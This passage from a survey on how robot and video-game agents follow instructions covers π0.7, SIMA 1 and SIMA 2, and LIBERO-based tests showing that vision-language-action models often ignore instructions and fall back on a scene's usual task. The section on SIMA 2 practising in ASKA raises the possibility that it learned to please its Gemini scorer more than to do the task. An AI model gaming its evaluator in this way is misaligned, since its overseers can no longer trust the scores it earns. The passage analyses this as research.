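On such tasks, π0.7 matched policies that the company had specialised for individual jobs. These included the π*0.6 policies for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, which had been improved with reinforcement learning. π0.7 was trained partly on recordings of those policies. When the researchers removed either the metadata or the recordings of earlier models, π0.7 did worse on all of these tasks, most clearly in how many it completed per hour.

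### Pictures of the next few seconds

At run time, a second network generates the subgoal images, since they show a state the robot has not reached yet. Ai and colleagues call this network a world model. They built it from BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model for generating and editing images, and trained it further on robot recordings, first-person videos of people and other web data. It receives the current camera images, the subtask and the metadata, and generates a picture of how each camera view should look at the end of the subtask. For "open the fridge door", the picture can show how the gripper holds the handle, which the words don't specify.

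The robot keeps moving while the world model generates a set of images, which takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end GPUs. The world model generates a new set whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it does not. To prepare π0.7 for imperfect images, the researchers trained it on generated images as well as real ones. A quarter of the real images came from the end of the current step, and the rest from random moments up to four seconds ahead.

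When subgoal images are used, the policy receives an instruction both as text and as an image of a state to reach. The image is a goal in Schaul and colleagues' sense, but it shows a state only seconds away. The world model, not the policy, determines which state the instruction requires.

### Unfamiliar rooms, odd requests and reversed habits

The broadest test of π0.7's instruction following took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to the model. Each of its 14 scenarios was a sequence of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying objects, opening furniture or wiping up a spill. The rooms were cluttered enough that the robot could have done many other things, so it had to rely on the instructions. π0.7 followed a high share of them and clearly outperformed π0.5 and π0.6, an intermediate model. But the training data is so broad that Ai and colleagues could not tell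 how novel these instructions were.

They therefore also wrote deliberately unusual requests. Some of the ordinary requests in this test were to put a spoon to the left of a fork and others were to put it to the right, and all three models handled them. A policy that performed one fixed task whenever it saw a spoon and a fork would have failed at least one of these. One unusual request was to "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and another was for whichever fruit lay on the biggest plate. π0.7 did much better on the unusual requests than the older models, and better still with subgoal images.

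Picking up a spoon is a routine movement for these robots, so the hard part was working out what the request referred to. When subgoal images helped, the world model probably handled some of that interpretation. It can generate an image of the gripper holding the spoon, and π0.7 then only needs to match the image. RT-2's written plans and SayCan's labels similarly turned odd requests into actions the policy could already perform.

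Two further tasks went against patterns in the training data. In the recordings of table clearing, trash goes into the trash bin and dishes go into a separate bin. In "Reverse Bussing", the robot had to do the opposite with seven dishes and utensils and five pieces of trash. The researchers had also collected many recordings of a robot moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but none of the reverse. In "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", the robot had to take a plate out of the microwave and put it in the fridge.

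π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks. In Reverse Bussing, a robot that sorted everything in the usual way would score zero out of twelve, so a good score shows that the instruction overrode the habit. The score for the fridge task is harder to interpret, because four of its six points are for opening and closing the two doors. A robot could earn these without ever moving the plate.

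In the fridge task, π0.7 did not reliably reverse the usual order when given only words, but it did when given subgoal images that the world model had generated from words. The policy could evidently make the necessary movements, as could Octo, which put a mushroom in a drawer when given a picture but not when given a sentence. The world model had also trained on large collections of images and videos in which plates go in and out of all sorts of places, so it was probably less tied to what the robots usually did.

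### The same task on a different robot

Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 on a familiar task with a different robot. They had recorded people folding shirts with a small two-armed robot, but never with a pair of large, heavy UR5e industrial arms. With subgoal images, π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e arms with a success rate of 80%. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms and had no chance to practise first, had a success rate of 80.6% across 30 trials.

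People who folded shirts with the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the larger UR5e arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the arms' size and position. So π0.7 did not simply replay a recorded sequence of movements when given the instruction. An agent that aims at a folded shirt would be expected to adapt in this way, but cloning could also produce the change. π0.7 had learned from recordings of the UR5e arms doing other jobs, and it may have applied their usual grip to cloth.

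### New tasks, with and without a coach

Given a single command, π0.7 could press down the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe a pair of headphones and spin a desk fan, even though nobody had collected recordings for these short tasks. Subgoal images made little difference to the results. Of all the π0.7 tests, these come closest to requiring a new behaviour. However, wiping and scooping are familiar motions applied to new objects, so most of the tasks could equally count as recombinations.

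π0.7 could not do longer tasks without help. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when the robot was told to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it one step at a time, with commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers also coached it through emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly with the same kind of coaching because they did not follow the individual commands well enough.

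The researchers then trained a high-level policy on the coaching sessions to replace the coach. This training didn't require anyone to steer the arms by remote control. The policy receives the images, the overall task and the subtasks so far, and writes the next subtask. Across five tasks, the robot did about as well with this policy as with a live coach.

The system learned a sequence of sentences from coaching. π0.7 could already move the arms to carry out each sentence separately, but it couldn't work out the sequence of steps from the overall request. Sergey Levine, one of the researchers, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that the model cannot make toast on a single command, but someone can walk it through the job. π0 had the same weakness in a milder form, since it packed groceries better with an expert's help.

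Wording also mattered a great deal. BusinessGhana reports that the success rate in an early air fryer experiment rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. The desired outcome had stayed the same, so the failures came from how the team had explained it. It is therefore risky to conclude from one failed command that a robot lacks a skill.

### What counts as a new task

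The air fryer demonstration depends on the task being new. The developers searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some recordings from DROID, a public dataset made with a different arm. They describe these as quite different from what π0.7 did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees, noting that the arm in the DROID video does nearly the same task when it opens an air fryer's drawer and puts in a bottle instead of a sweet potato.

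The objection is a good one, and it makes the task look more like a recombination than a new behaviour. But π0.7 had to transfer whatever it learned from that video to a different robot, kitchen and object. It also failed to finish the task when given only the command, so it evidently had no complete routine to retrieve from the words "air fryer".

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say definitively which tasks are "seen" and which are "unseen" in a dataset this large, because a related skill may appear under a different label or as part of another task. They suspect that π0.7 often "remixes" behaviours it has learned, and they argue that such remixing is compositional generalisation. The distinction between seen and unseen tasks may not matter to someone who wants a sweet potato cooked, but it matters for predicting what happens when nothing in the data closely resembles a request.

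Novelty still appears to lower the success rate. Seen tasks often succeed more than 90% of the time, while unseen tasks, or seen tasks on a robot that never trained on them, succeed 60–80% of the time. If some of the "unseen" tasks have close matches in the training data, the rate for truly new ones may be lower.

Two experiments examined how π0.7's abilities depend on its data. In the first, the researchers ranked recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, each with and without metadata. With metadata, performance kept improving as they added more recordings, even though the average quality fell. Without it, the additional poor recordings could make the policy worse. The metadata therefore changed what the policy could learn from the same recordings, as well as providing a way to adjust the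 robot after training.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested the effect of variety by comparing a model trained without the 20% of the data that had the greatest diversity of tasks with one trained without a random 20%. Removing the diverse data reduced performance on short unseen tasks much more. This supports the view that π0.7 handles new requests by drawing on a wide range of demonstrated behaviours. It does not show how far the model can go beyond those behaviours, because the most diverse recordings are also the most likely to contain something close to the test tasks.

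As of early December 2026, π0.7 is the newest model that Physical Intelligence has announced by name. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published in October, offers outside developers access to its "latest models" without identifying a successor. The company expects developers to upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model, test it and use the failures to decide what to record next. Commercial jobs such as loading trucks with gravel or finishing machine parts evidently still require new demonstrations, even with a good prompt.

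## SIMA and SIMA 2: following instructions in video games

SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) is Google DeepMind's agent for following instructions in video games. A user types an instruction such as "cut the potato" or "go to your ship", and the agent tries to carry it out with the game's ordinary controls. The company presented SIMA 1 in March 2024 and SIMA 2 in November 2025. SIMA 1 learned by imitating players, much as RT-1 learned by imitating operators. SIMA 2 also practised in the games and received rewards for following instructions, so part of its training was goal-conditioned reinforcement learning with the instruction as the goal.

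### Pixels in, key presses out

In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) gave SIMA 1 the same interface as a human player. The agent receives the screen image and a written instruction, and it outputs key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal state, so it can tell where the nearest tree is or how much wood it is carrying only if the screen shows it. The games run in real time and continue while the network computes. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, calls this way of playing "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

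The interface makes it easy to move to a new game because the keyboard and mouse stay the same. It also makes new verbs easier to learn than they are for a robot. A robot needs different arm movements to wipe and to fold, and RT-2 could not learn those from the web. In many games, however, a player grabs, mines or operates something by pointing at it and pressing the left mouse button. An agent that has never mined may already know the movement and only need to learn when to use it.

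### How SIMA 1 learned

Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) lists nine commercial games and four simpler worlds built for research. The games include No Man's Sky, in which players explore planets and fly spaceships; Valheim, a Viking survival game; and Goat Simulator 3, in which players control a destructive goat. The researchers focused on instructions that can be carried out in about ten seconds or less.

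SIMA 1 combines two pretrained vision models with parts trained from scratch, including a memory of earlier moments. One vision model was pretrained to match images with text, and the other to predict video. The agent was trained by behaviour cloning to output eight actions at a time. It was also trained to predict whether the instructed task was complete, but this extra objective did not reward it for completing the task.

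At run time, the researchers strengthened the instruction's effect with classifier-free guidance, which here compares the network's scores for each action with and without the instruction. π0.7 later used the same technique for its metadata. In the three research worlds where Abi Raad and colleagues tested this, SIMA 1 did noticeably worse without guidance, but still much better than an agent that had no language.

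Beyond the most basic skills, the probability that an agent assigned to players' actions in unseen recordings had at most a weak correlation with its success at carrying out instructions in the game. The researchers therefore had to let the agents play to evaluate them.

### Instructions before the play, descriptions after it

Both SIMA agents learned from two main kinds of recording. In one, a person plays freely and afterwards adds instructions that would have led to those actions. In the other, called "Setter-Solver", one person watches the game and gives live instructions to a second person, who controls the character.

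Only the second method makes the instruction a cause of the recorded behaviour. If the Setter had asked for berries instead of wood, the Solver would have acted differently. But if someone who chopped trees alone had later labelled the recording "collect berries", it would still show tree-chopping. The player's intention may have caused both the actions and the label, but the label was written too late to affect the actions.

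Behaviour cloning uses both kinds of recording in the same way, to estimate P(a | o, ℓ), the probability of action a given observation o and a recording labelled ℓ. A user needs P(a | o, do(ℓ)), the probability that a player would take that action after someone gives the instruction ℓ. The notation do(ℓ) means setting ℓ from outside instead of finding it in the data. For Setter-Solver recordings, the two probabilities are equal if both people can see everything that affects both the request and the response. For descriptions added later, setting ℓ has no effect on what the player did, so P(a | o, do(ℓ)) equals P(a | o), which can be very different from P(a | o, ℓ).

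For example, a player might reach a fork in a cave, with coal down one branch, and pick a branch at random. If the player finds the coal, the description written later may be "mine the coal". If the branch is a dead end, it may be "explore the cave". Every recording labelled "mine the coal" would then show a player who happened to go the right way, and an agent trained to imitate those recordings would not learn to turn back from a dead end. In a Setter-Solver recording, the player is asked for coal at the fork, so the instruction still applies while the player takes the wrong branch and walks back.

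Hindsight relabelling has this drawback whenever luck affects the result. Descriptions written afterwards are still useful, because Lynch and Sermanet's robot learned from them and they let players behave naturally instead of waiting for orders. Whichever method supplied the data, the instruction is an input to the finished agent's network, so it can affect the agent's actions.

The two-person method also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to use the words. The Setter can see the screen and will often ask for something that suits the scene, so an agent might guess the request from the picture. RT-1's developers reduced this problem by having software choose the instructions at random. Neither SIMA paper compares agents trained on only one kind of recording, so the practical effect of the difference is unknown.

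### Playing without language

Abi Raad and colleagues tested whether SIMA 1 needed its instructions by training and testing another agent without any language. This agent would have done well if the tasks had been obvious from the screen. The researchers point out that an agent in a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot may cut the carrot without using the instruction, and they recommend testing several instructions from the same starting point.

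In its announcement, Google DeepMind compares each agent with specialists trained on a single game or research world. On average, SIMA 1 scored about 165% of the specialists' performance, and the agent without language scored just over 30%. The agent without language behaved sensibly but aimlessly. For example, it gathered resources, as players often do, when the task was to walk somewhere.

In a separate test in No Man's Sky, the actual success rates were 34% for SIMA 1, 11% for the agent without language and 60% for experienced human players. The human score is low partly because the judges counted any irrelevant action before the task as a failure, so success depended on behavior as well as on the result. Some players failed the task "recharge the mining beam" because they opened the starship menu first.

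The gap between 34% and 11% shows that language made a large difference, which SIMA 1's success rate alone could not show. But the gap is not evidence that SIMA 1 treated its instruction as a goal. SIMA 1 would also beat an agent without language if each instruction merely selected one of many stored routines, because the other agent would have no instruction to select the right one. The agent without language was also a separate network trained without words, so the comparison does not show what SIMA 1 itself would do if its instruction were missing or misleading.

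### Games left out of training

The researchers also trained agents on all the environments except one and tested them on the one left out. On average, these agents scored about 90% of what the specialists did. The specialists were a modest standard, since SIMA 1, which trained on all the environments, scored about 165% of what they did. Leaving an environment out of training therefore lowered an agent's score there by nearly half on average.

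Some of these games were not entirely new to the agents, because the vision models had already trained on images from them. Goat Simulator 3 was a cleaner test because no part of the agent, including its vision models, had trained on it, and the agent still did about as well as the specialist. It was better than the specialist at skills common to many games, such as going down a hill or picking out an object by colour, but worse at interactions peculiar to Goat Simulator 3.

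Pretraining the vision models helped overall, but the benefit was not statistically significant in three of the seven environments. SIMA 1 had no comparable pretraining for language and learned words only from the gameplay annotations, which limited it to their vocabulary.

### SIMA 2: imitation, added reasoning and rewards

Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) built SIMA 2 from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's general-purpose model. SIMA 2 writes its actions as text in a fixed format, which software converts into mouse movements, mouse clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. It can also reason privately and talk to the user in the same stream of text.

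The first stage was supervised training, mostly on recordings of people playing. The researchers divided the recordings into short spans with one instruction each and mixed in some of Gemini's original training data, as RT-2's training had done with web data. Including this data was crucial for keeping Gemini's ability to reason, hold a conversation and respond to prompts.

Recordings of play don't contain the player's thoughts, so Gemini Pro, a larger model, added reasoning and dialogue to a small share of the examples, all from successful recordings. The added text fitted the actions and what was visible at each moment. The researchers call this "bridge" data because it connects high-level language with key presses. It includes examples of correcting errors, following several instructions in a row and standing still after finishing.

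The person in the recording did not act on the reasoning in the bridge data, so that reasoning has the same weakness as descriptions added after free play. The finished agent reasons before it acts, and this reasoning can influence its actions. But SIMA 2 learned to produce explanations that fit actions someone had already taken, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence of why it pressed a particular key.

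The last stage was reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked for success. People suggested many of the tasks after looking around a randomly chosen place in a game. The researchers also ran the checking functions over the human recordings to find moments when a task had been completed, then paired each one with a nearby game state as the starting point. They removed tasks that a person could not finish in time.

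SIMA 2 received a reward for passing the check or for correctly answering a question about what was on the screen. Some tasks had extra rewards to encourage it to follow instructions closely. At this stage, a player's exact key presses no longer mattered.

However, the check is often narrower than the instruction. Commercial games don't report whether an arbitrary request was carried out, so most of the checks used in them look for particular text, colours or key presses. Abi Raad and colleagues had already pointed out that some requests, such as "see if you can jump over this chasm", are hard to express as a state of the game. SIMA 2's rewards therefore cover only part of what a user could ask for, and its ability to handle other requests has to come from imitation, Gemini's pretraining or generalisation from the rewarded tasks. Bolton and colleagues don't report how well the agent played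 before reinforcement learning, so the contribution of the rewards is unknown.

### Results in familiar games

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, on average, in the games and research worlds that SIMA 2 had trained on. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) gives success rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. The comparison between the two agents slightly favours SIMA 2, because SIMA 1 had not trained on some of the games, such as Space Engineers. The tests started from saved positions that were not in the training data, and the human scores came from people who had played the games before.

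SIMA 2 came close to human performance at moving objects and interacting with things, but was further behind at gathering resources and fighting. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly. Human players also struggled with the time limits, some of which were only three seconds.

The improvement cannot be credited to Gemini alone, because SIMA 2 also had new data and reinforcement learning. Gemini's general knowledge was evidently not enough to control a game character. Without any training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time on the tests that software could score, and the larger Pro model 7.0%, even after the researchers had put considerable effort into the prompts.

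These were 2025 models, so the figures are weak evidence of what newer ones can do. *VLMs are Native Action Models*, for instance, reports usable robot movements from a model with no robot training. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general-purpose agents a single instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon, which they did in just over 27 hours. The agents wrote 2,783 programs that controlled their characters through a software library. The result therefore shows that they could pursue a distant goal in a game, but it doesn't show whether they could play it from the screen with a keyboard and mouse.

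Training on gameplay cost SIMA 2 some of Gemini's other abilities. Bolton and colleagues compared it with the same Gemini model without the game training:

| Benchmark | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The percentages are relative to the original model's scores. The researchers call the losses minor, which understates a drop of a quarter in mathematics, but SIMA 2 clearly still worked as a language model.

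### Minecraft, ASKA and first-time players

Bolton and colleagues kept two games out of training for numerical tests: Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game that first became available in June 2024. Although SIMA 2 had never practised in Minecraft, Gemini had been trained on plenty of web material about the game. ASKA was much more recent, so it was a better test of how SIMA 2 handled an unfamiliar game.

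In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, such as harvesting coal and fighting zombies. SIMA 1 did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 also did better in ASKA, where SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something right beside it. When asked to find a campfire, SIMA 2 looked around, identified a possible campfire in the distance, went to check and reported that it had found one.

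To see how hard the tasks were, the researchers recruited people who had played other video games but not Minecraft or ASKA, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. These beginners succeeded on about 19% of attempts at 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of attempts at 25 ASKA tasks. The researchers counted only first attempts, because people were no longer beginners after two or three tasks.

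The 26 categories out of 50 and the newcomers' 19% do not show that SIMA 2 is far better than the newcomers, because each category had 15 different starting worlds and one success may have been enough for a category to count. Bolton and colleagues also warn against reading too much into direct comparisons, since people more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly.

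They also guided SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. No game in its training had such a device. SIMA 2 worked out how to use it from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold", an instruction to hold down the left mouse button. Using the device was a new behaviour that relied on a familiar physical action. As with π0.7 and the air fryer, a person supplied the sequence of steps.

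### Emojis, sketches and other demonstrations

SIMA 2 can follow kinds of instructions that its training never paired with actions. All its gameplay data was in English, but it has followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese. When given emojis of an axe and a tree, it chopped down a tree. It also chopped one down when a user drew a tree and asked it to find that kind of object and interact with it appropriately. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there.

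These are all demonstrations without success rates, and Bolton and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made or how often SIMA 2 misunderstood. The examples show that SIMA 2 can follow such requests even when no sentence in its gameplay data is close to them. But most of them ask for something familiar, such as chopping a tree or walking to a house, in an unfamiliar way. In the terms used for robot instructions, they are reworded requests or new descriptions of objects, not requests for new behaviour.

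Other demonstrations add Gemini Pro as a second model, which watches the game and regularly gives SIMA 2 new instructions. In one, the user says "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". When the user then says "Go right", the system goes left. Gemini Pro can remember the first request and tell SIMA 2 to go left, so the demonstration doesn't show that SIMA 2 alone could reverse the meaning of a command. In another, the two models build a campfire by following a diagram of the steps.

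### Standing still when the task is done

An agent that keeps acting after it finishes a task may undo its own work, and a user cannot easily give it the next instruction. For some tasks, Bolton and colleagues therefore limited how many actions SIMA 2 could take after completing the task. For others, the text indicating success had to stay on the screen for several seconds, so an agent that opened the right menu but quickly moved on would fail. The robot in *RT-Sketch* that kept rearranging objects after matching its goal picture would also have done badly under such rules.

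An agent that had achieved its goal would be expected to stand still, but SIMA 2 could also have learned to stop by imitation, because the bridge data contained examples in which the right thing to do after the task was nothing. A more informative test would be to put out the campfire the agent had just lit and see whether the agent relit it. Bolton and colleagues report no such test and no separate score for standing still.

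### Practising in ASKA without human players

After its main training, SIMA 2 improved at the game ASKA without any recordings of people playing it. One Gemini model set a task that seemed achievable in the current situation. SIMA 2 attempted the task, and another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeated.

A score of 50 or more counted as success. The scoring instructions covered whether the agent had completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The researchers had adjusted these instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos. This method gives a reward for almost any sentence, without anyone having to write a check for it. It is also a looser goal than the test on states in Andrychowicz and colleagues' work, because two attempts with the same result can receive different scores.

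The researchers first used a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. At the start, SIMA 2 scored at least 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it scored at least 50 on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more.

The same Gemini scorer provided both the training signal and the final scores, which weakens the comparison with people. SIMA 2 may have learned partly to do what that scorer rates highly. If the scorer mistook one building for another, more training would have reinforced the mistake.

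A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Gemini chose tasks that would help the agent advance in the game and focused on the agent's weaker skills, including using a crafting menu unlike those in its training games. The researchers then told the improved agent step by step how to progress. It built a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 did not manage. Whether the agent built a shelter doesn't depend on a model's score, so SIMA 2 had clearly gained some real skill.

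Practice also transferred between worlds generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates explorable scenes from text or images. After SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy shop, it scored higher on most of its tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. One of these tasks was walking to a red mushroom. The tasks mainly involved finding the way to something, so the result is evidence of better navigation more than of a wider range of behaviour.

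*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) removes human players from the first stage of gameplay training too. A coding agent writes small games, instructions and success checks. It then writes programs that solve the tasks, so each task is set before the behaviour is produced, as in the Setter-Solver recordings. The programs can read the game's internal state, but they act through the keyboard and mouse, so their play can train an agent that sees only the screen.

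SIMA 2 appears to be the latest version as of early December 2026. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented it as Google DeepMind's current game-playing agent in August, and the benchmark paper *GTAGym* (2026), published in November, mentions no successor. Google DeepMind now intends to study agents in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game in which plans can take months to produce results. SIMA 2 has only a short memory of what it has done, because a longer one would make it too slow to play in real time.

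## Tests that change the instruction and keep the scene

When a robot completes a familiar task in a familiar scene, it may have followed the instruction or simply recognised the scene. Researchers can check which by keeping the scene and changing the instruction. Most tests of this kind use LIBERO's simulated household tasks. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced them for studying lifelong learning, in which a robot builds on earlier tasks to learn new ones. VLA developers now mostly use them as a standard test. They fine-tune a model on LIBERO's demonstrations and report its success rate on four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and several other models average above 95%.

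Those scores are less impressive than they look. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different positions. In Spatial, Object and Long, each scene also has only one task, so a robot that recognises the scene doesn't need the instruction. Only Goal uses one scene for all ten of its tasks.

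### Why training can leave the instruction unused

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain the problem with conditional mutual information. The quantity I(A; L | O) is the amount that the instruction L reveals about the action A to someone who already has the observation O. It can never exceed the uncertainty about the instruction itself:

I(A; L | O) = H(L | O) − H(L | A, O) ≤ H(L | O),

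where H is entropy, a measure of average uncertainty in bits. If every picture of a closed cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", the picture determines the instruction. Then H(L | O) is zero, and so is I(A; L | O). For every pair of observation o and instruction ℓ in the recordings, the best predictor of the next action a is

π(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o).

A network that ignores the words can therefore predict the demonstrators' actions as well as one that uses them. Training can still produce a network that uses the words, but it does not favor one. The recordings also do not show what the robot should do if someone gives a different instruction in front of the same cabinet. Its response will depend on its pretraining and on which solution was easiest to learn.

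Most real datasets are less extreme. Suppose a scene contains a bowl, a plate and a stove. In 90% of its demonstrations the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate", and in the other 10% it is "put the bowl on the stove". A policy that always puts the bowl on the plate will succeed in 90% of trials, as long as the test uses the two instructions in the same proportions. The uncertainty about the instruction is

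−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the instruction can carry at most 0.47 bits per episode. With an even split it could carry 1 bit, and the policy that ignores it would succeed only half the time. More generally, if k equally common tasks share a starting scene, such a policy can succeed in at most 1/k of trials, as Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, point out.

The 0.47 bits are the total for the whole episode, so if the episode has 200 actions, that is less than 0.003 bits per action, while small errors in the arm's movement add to the training loss at every step. Kim and colleagues' scooping task had the same problem, because the name of the food mattered only briefly.

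The 90% score also hides the policy's complete failure to put the bowl on the stove. Scoring instructions in pairs would expose this. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, runs each situation twice from the same start with different requests, such as turning left and going straight on. The pairs are designed so that a system that ignores the passenger cannot pass both runs.

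### Taking the instruction away

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA in the usual way but never gave it an instruction. On 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same design with instructions. With 50 trials per task, a difference this small could be due to chance.

They repeated the experiment on LIBERO. In a related test, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026, *When Vision Overrides Language*) gave blank instructions to models that had been trained with instructions.

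| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' model, with instructions | 97.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| The same design, trained without instructions | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, blank instruction | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5, blank instruction | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0, blank instruction | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |

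These results closely match the 1/k rule. Goal has ten tasks in one scene, so a policy without instructions should succeed about 10% of the time, and three of the four did. In the other groups, OpenVLA-OFT and the model trained without instructions did nearly as well as a normal VLA. *LIBERO-Plus* also tested OpenVLA-OFT with blank instructions but reported a large drop only on Long. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% on Goal here.

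π0's low scores do not necessarily mean that it understood its instructions better. A blank instruction is unlike anything in its training, and it might disrupt the policy even in a scene with only one possible task.

Recordings with more varied tasks seem to make the instruction more useful. Lian and colleagues also trained on real recordings from the WidowX arm and from the robot used for RT-1. The training loss was about 60% higher without instructions than with them (0.13 versus 0.08), so the words clearly helped to predict the actions, although Lian and colleagues call the two values comparable. This makes sense, since software had chosen the instructions for RT-1's recordings at random. The model trained without instructions almost never succeeded in simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings.

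### New wording and new tasks

A test can reword the instruction or ask for a different task. A policy that ignores the instruction easily passes the first kind of test, because the robot should do the same thing as before, but it fails the second, because the robot should now do something different.

*LIBERO-Plus* includes 10,030 variations on LIBERO tasks, covering seven kinds of change, including lighting, camera position and the wording of the instruction. A language model reworded the instructions to make them longer or more roundabout, for example by calling a plate "the flat surface used for holding food". With these instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, π0's from 94.2% to 61.0% and the original OpenVLA's from 76.5% to 26.8%. The average fall across the ten models tested was 25.3 percentage points, the second smallest for any kind of change. Moving the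 camera or starting the arm in a different pose lowered success much more.

Newer models handle reworded instructions better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on this part of the benchmark, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% for a model trained only on standard LIBERO. *RoboSeed* warns that its result does not show that the model understands all language variations. That caution is justified, because the model could have recognised many of the scenes without reading the instruction.

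*LIBERO-Plus* therefore also changed the task. In a scene where the robot had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, it was told to pick up the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs examined, the robot picked up the usual object.

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on reworded instructions and on new tasks, with 50 trials per task. They built the new tasks from objects and actions that had appeared in training. On Goal, all three models did about as well with reworded instructions as with the originals, but almost never completed the new tasks.

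The result on Goal is especially informative because the models do use their instructions there. If they ignored them, they would succeed only about 10% of the time on the original tasks. They can choose among the ten trained tasks but cannot combine familiar objects and actions into an eleventh, as one would expect if the instruction only selected a trained behaviour. However, the success rates do not show what the robots did instead, so some may have attempted the right task and failed.

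Zhou and colleagues also moved the objects on Goal while keeping the task and wording the same. OpenVLA and π0 then scored 0%, and π0.5 averaged 38%. π0.5 succeeded at least 88% of the time on some tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, but never on five others.

### What the robot does instead

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF (short for "counterfactual"), a benchmark that records both whether the robot followed the instruction and whether it did the scene's usual task. Its 50 tasks place new instructions in LIBERO scenes. Some tasks involve an object that used to be part of the background, and 15 tasks involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data. The table shows how often the gripper touched an object and how often the robot finished the corresponding task.

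| Model | Requested object: touched / task finished | Usual object: touched / task finished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% / 0.4% | 83.6% / 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% / 9.6% | 63.0% / 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% / 13.2% | 65.6% / 60.9% |

When asked for something else, OpenVLA-OFT still finished the scene's usual task nearly 80% of the time. This scene shortcut, doing the usual task regardless of the instruction, explains most of its failures, because the arm moved competently but towards the wrong object.

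In one group of scenes, the researchers removed the usual object and gave the same new instructions. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%, and the share of trials in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The robots could therefore follow these instructions more often than they had in the first test, although a less crowded table may also have made the tasks easier.

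Hou and Zhao's benchmark, LangGap, breaks the failures down by the part of the instruction that changed. They took LIBERO scenes and wrote instructions for other tasks that were physically possible with the objects on the table. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the 59 new ones.

| What the new instruction changes | Tasks | π0.5's success |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
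| Where to put it | 13 | 0% |
| Which of several similar objects to take, by its position | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5 responded to some of the new instructions, since a policy that always did the usual task would score 0% on every row. Its success with new objects ranged from 0% to 80% across tasks, which Hou and Zhao attribute to partial matches with training.

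In 260 attempts, π0.5 never put an object in a newly requested place. One possible reason is that once the gripper holds the usual object, the camera image looks like the middle of a familiar demonstration, so the model tends to continue to the familiar destination. The instruction would have to override that tendency late in the task.

### Instructions that contradict the scene

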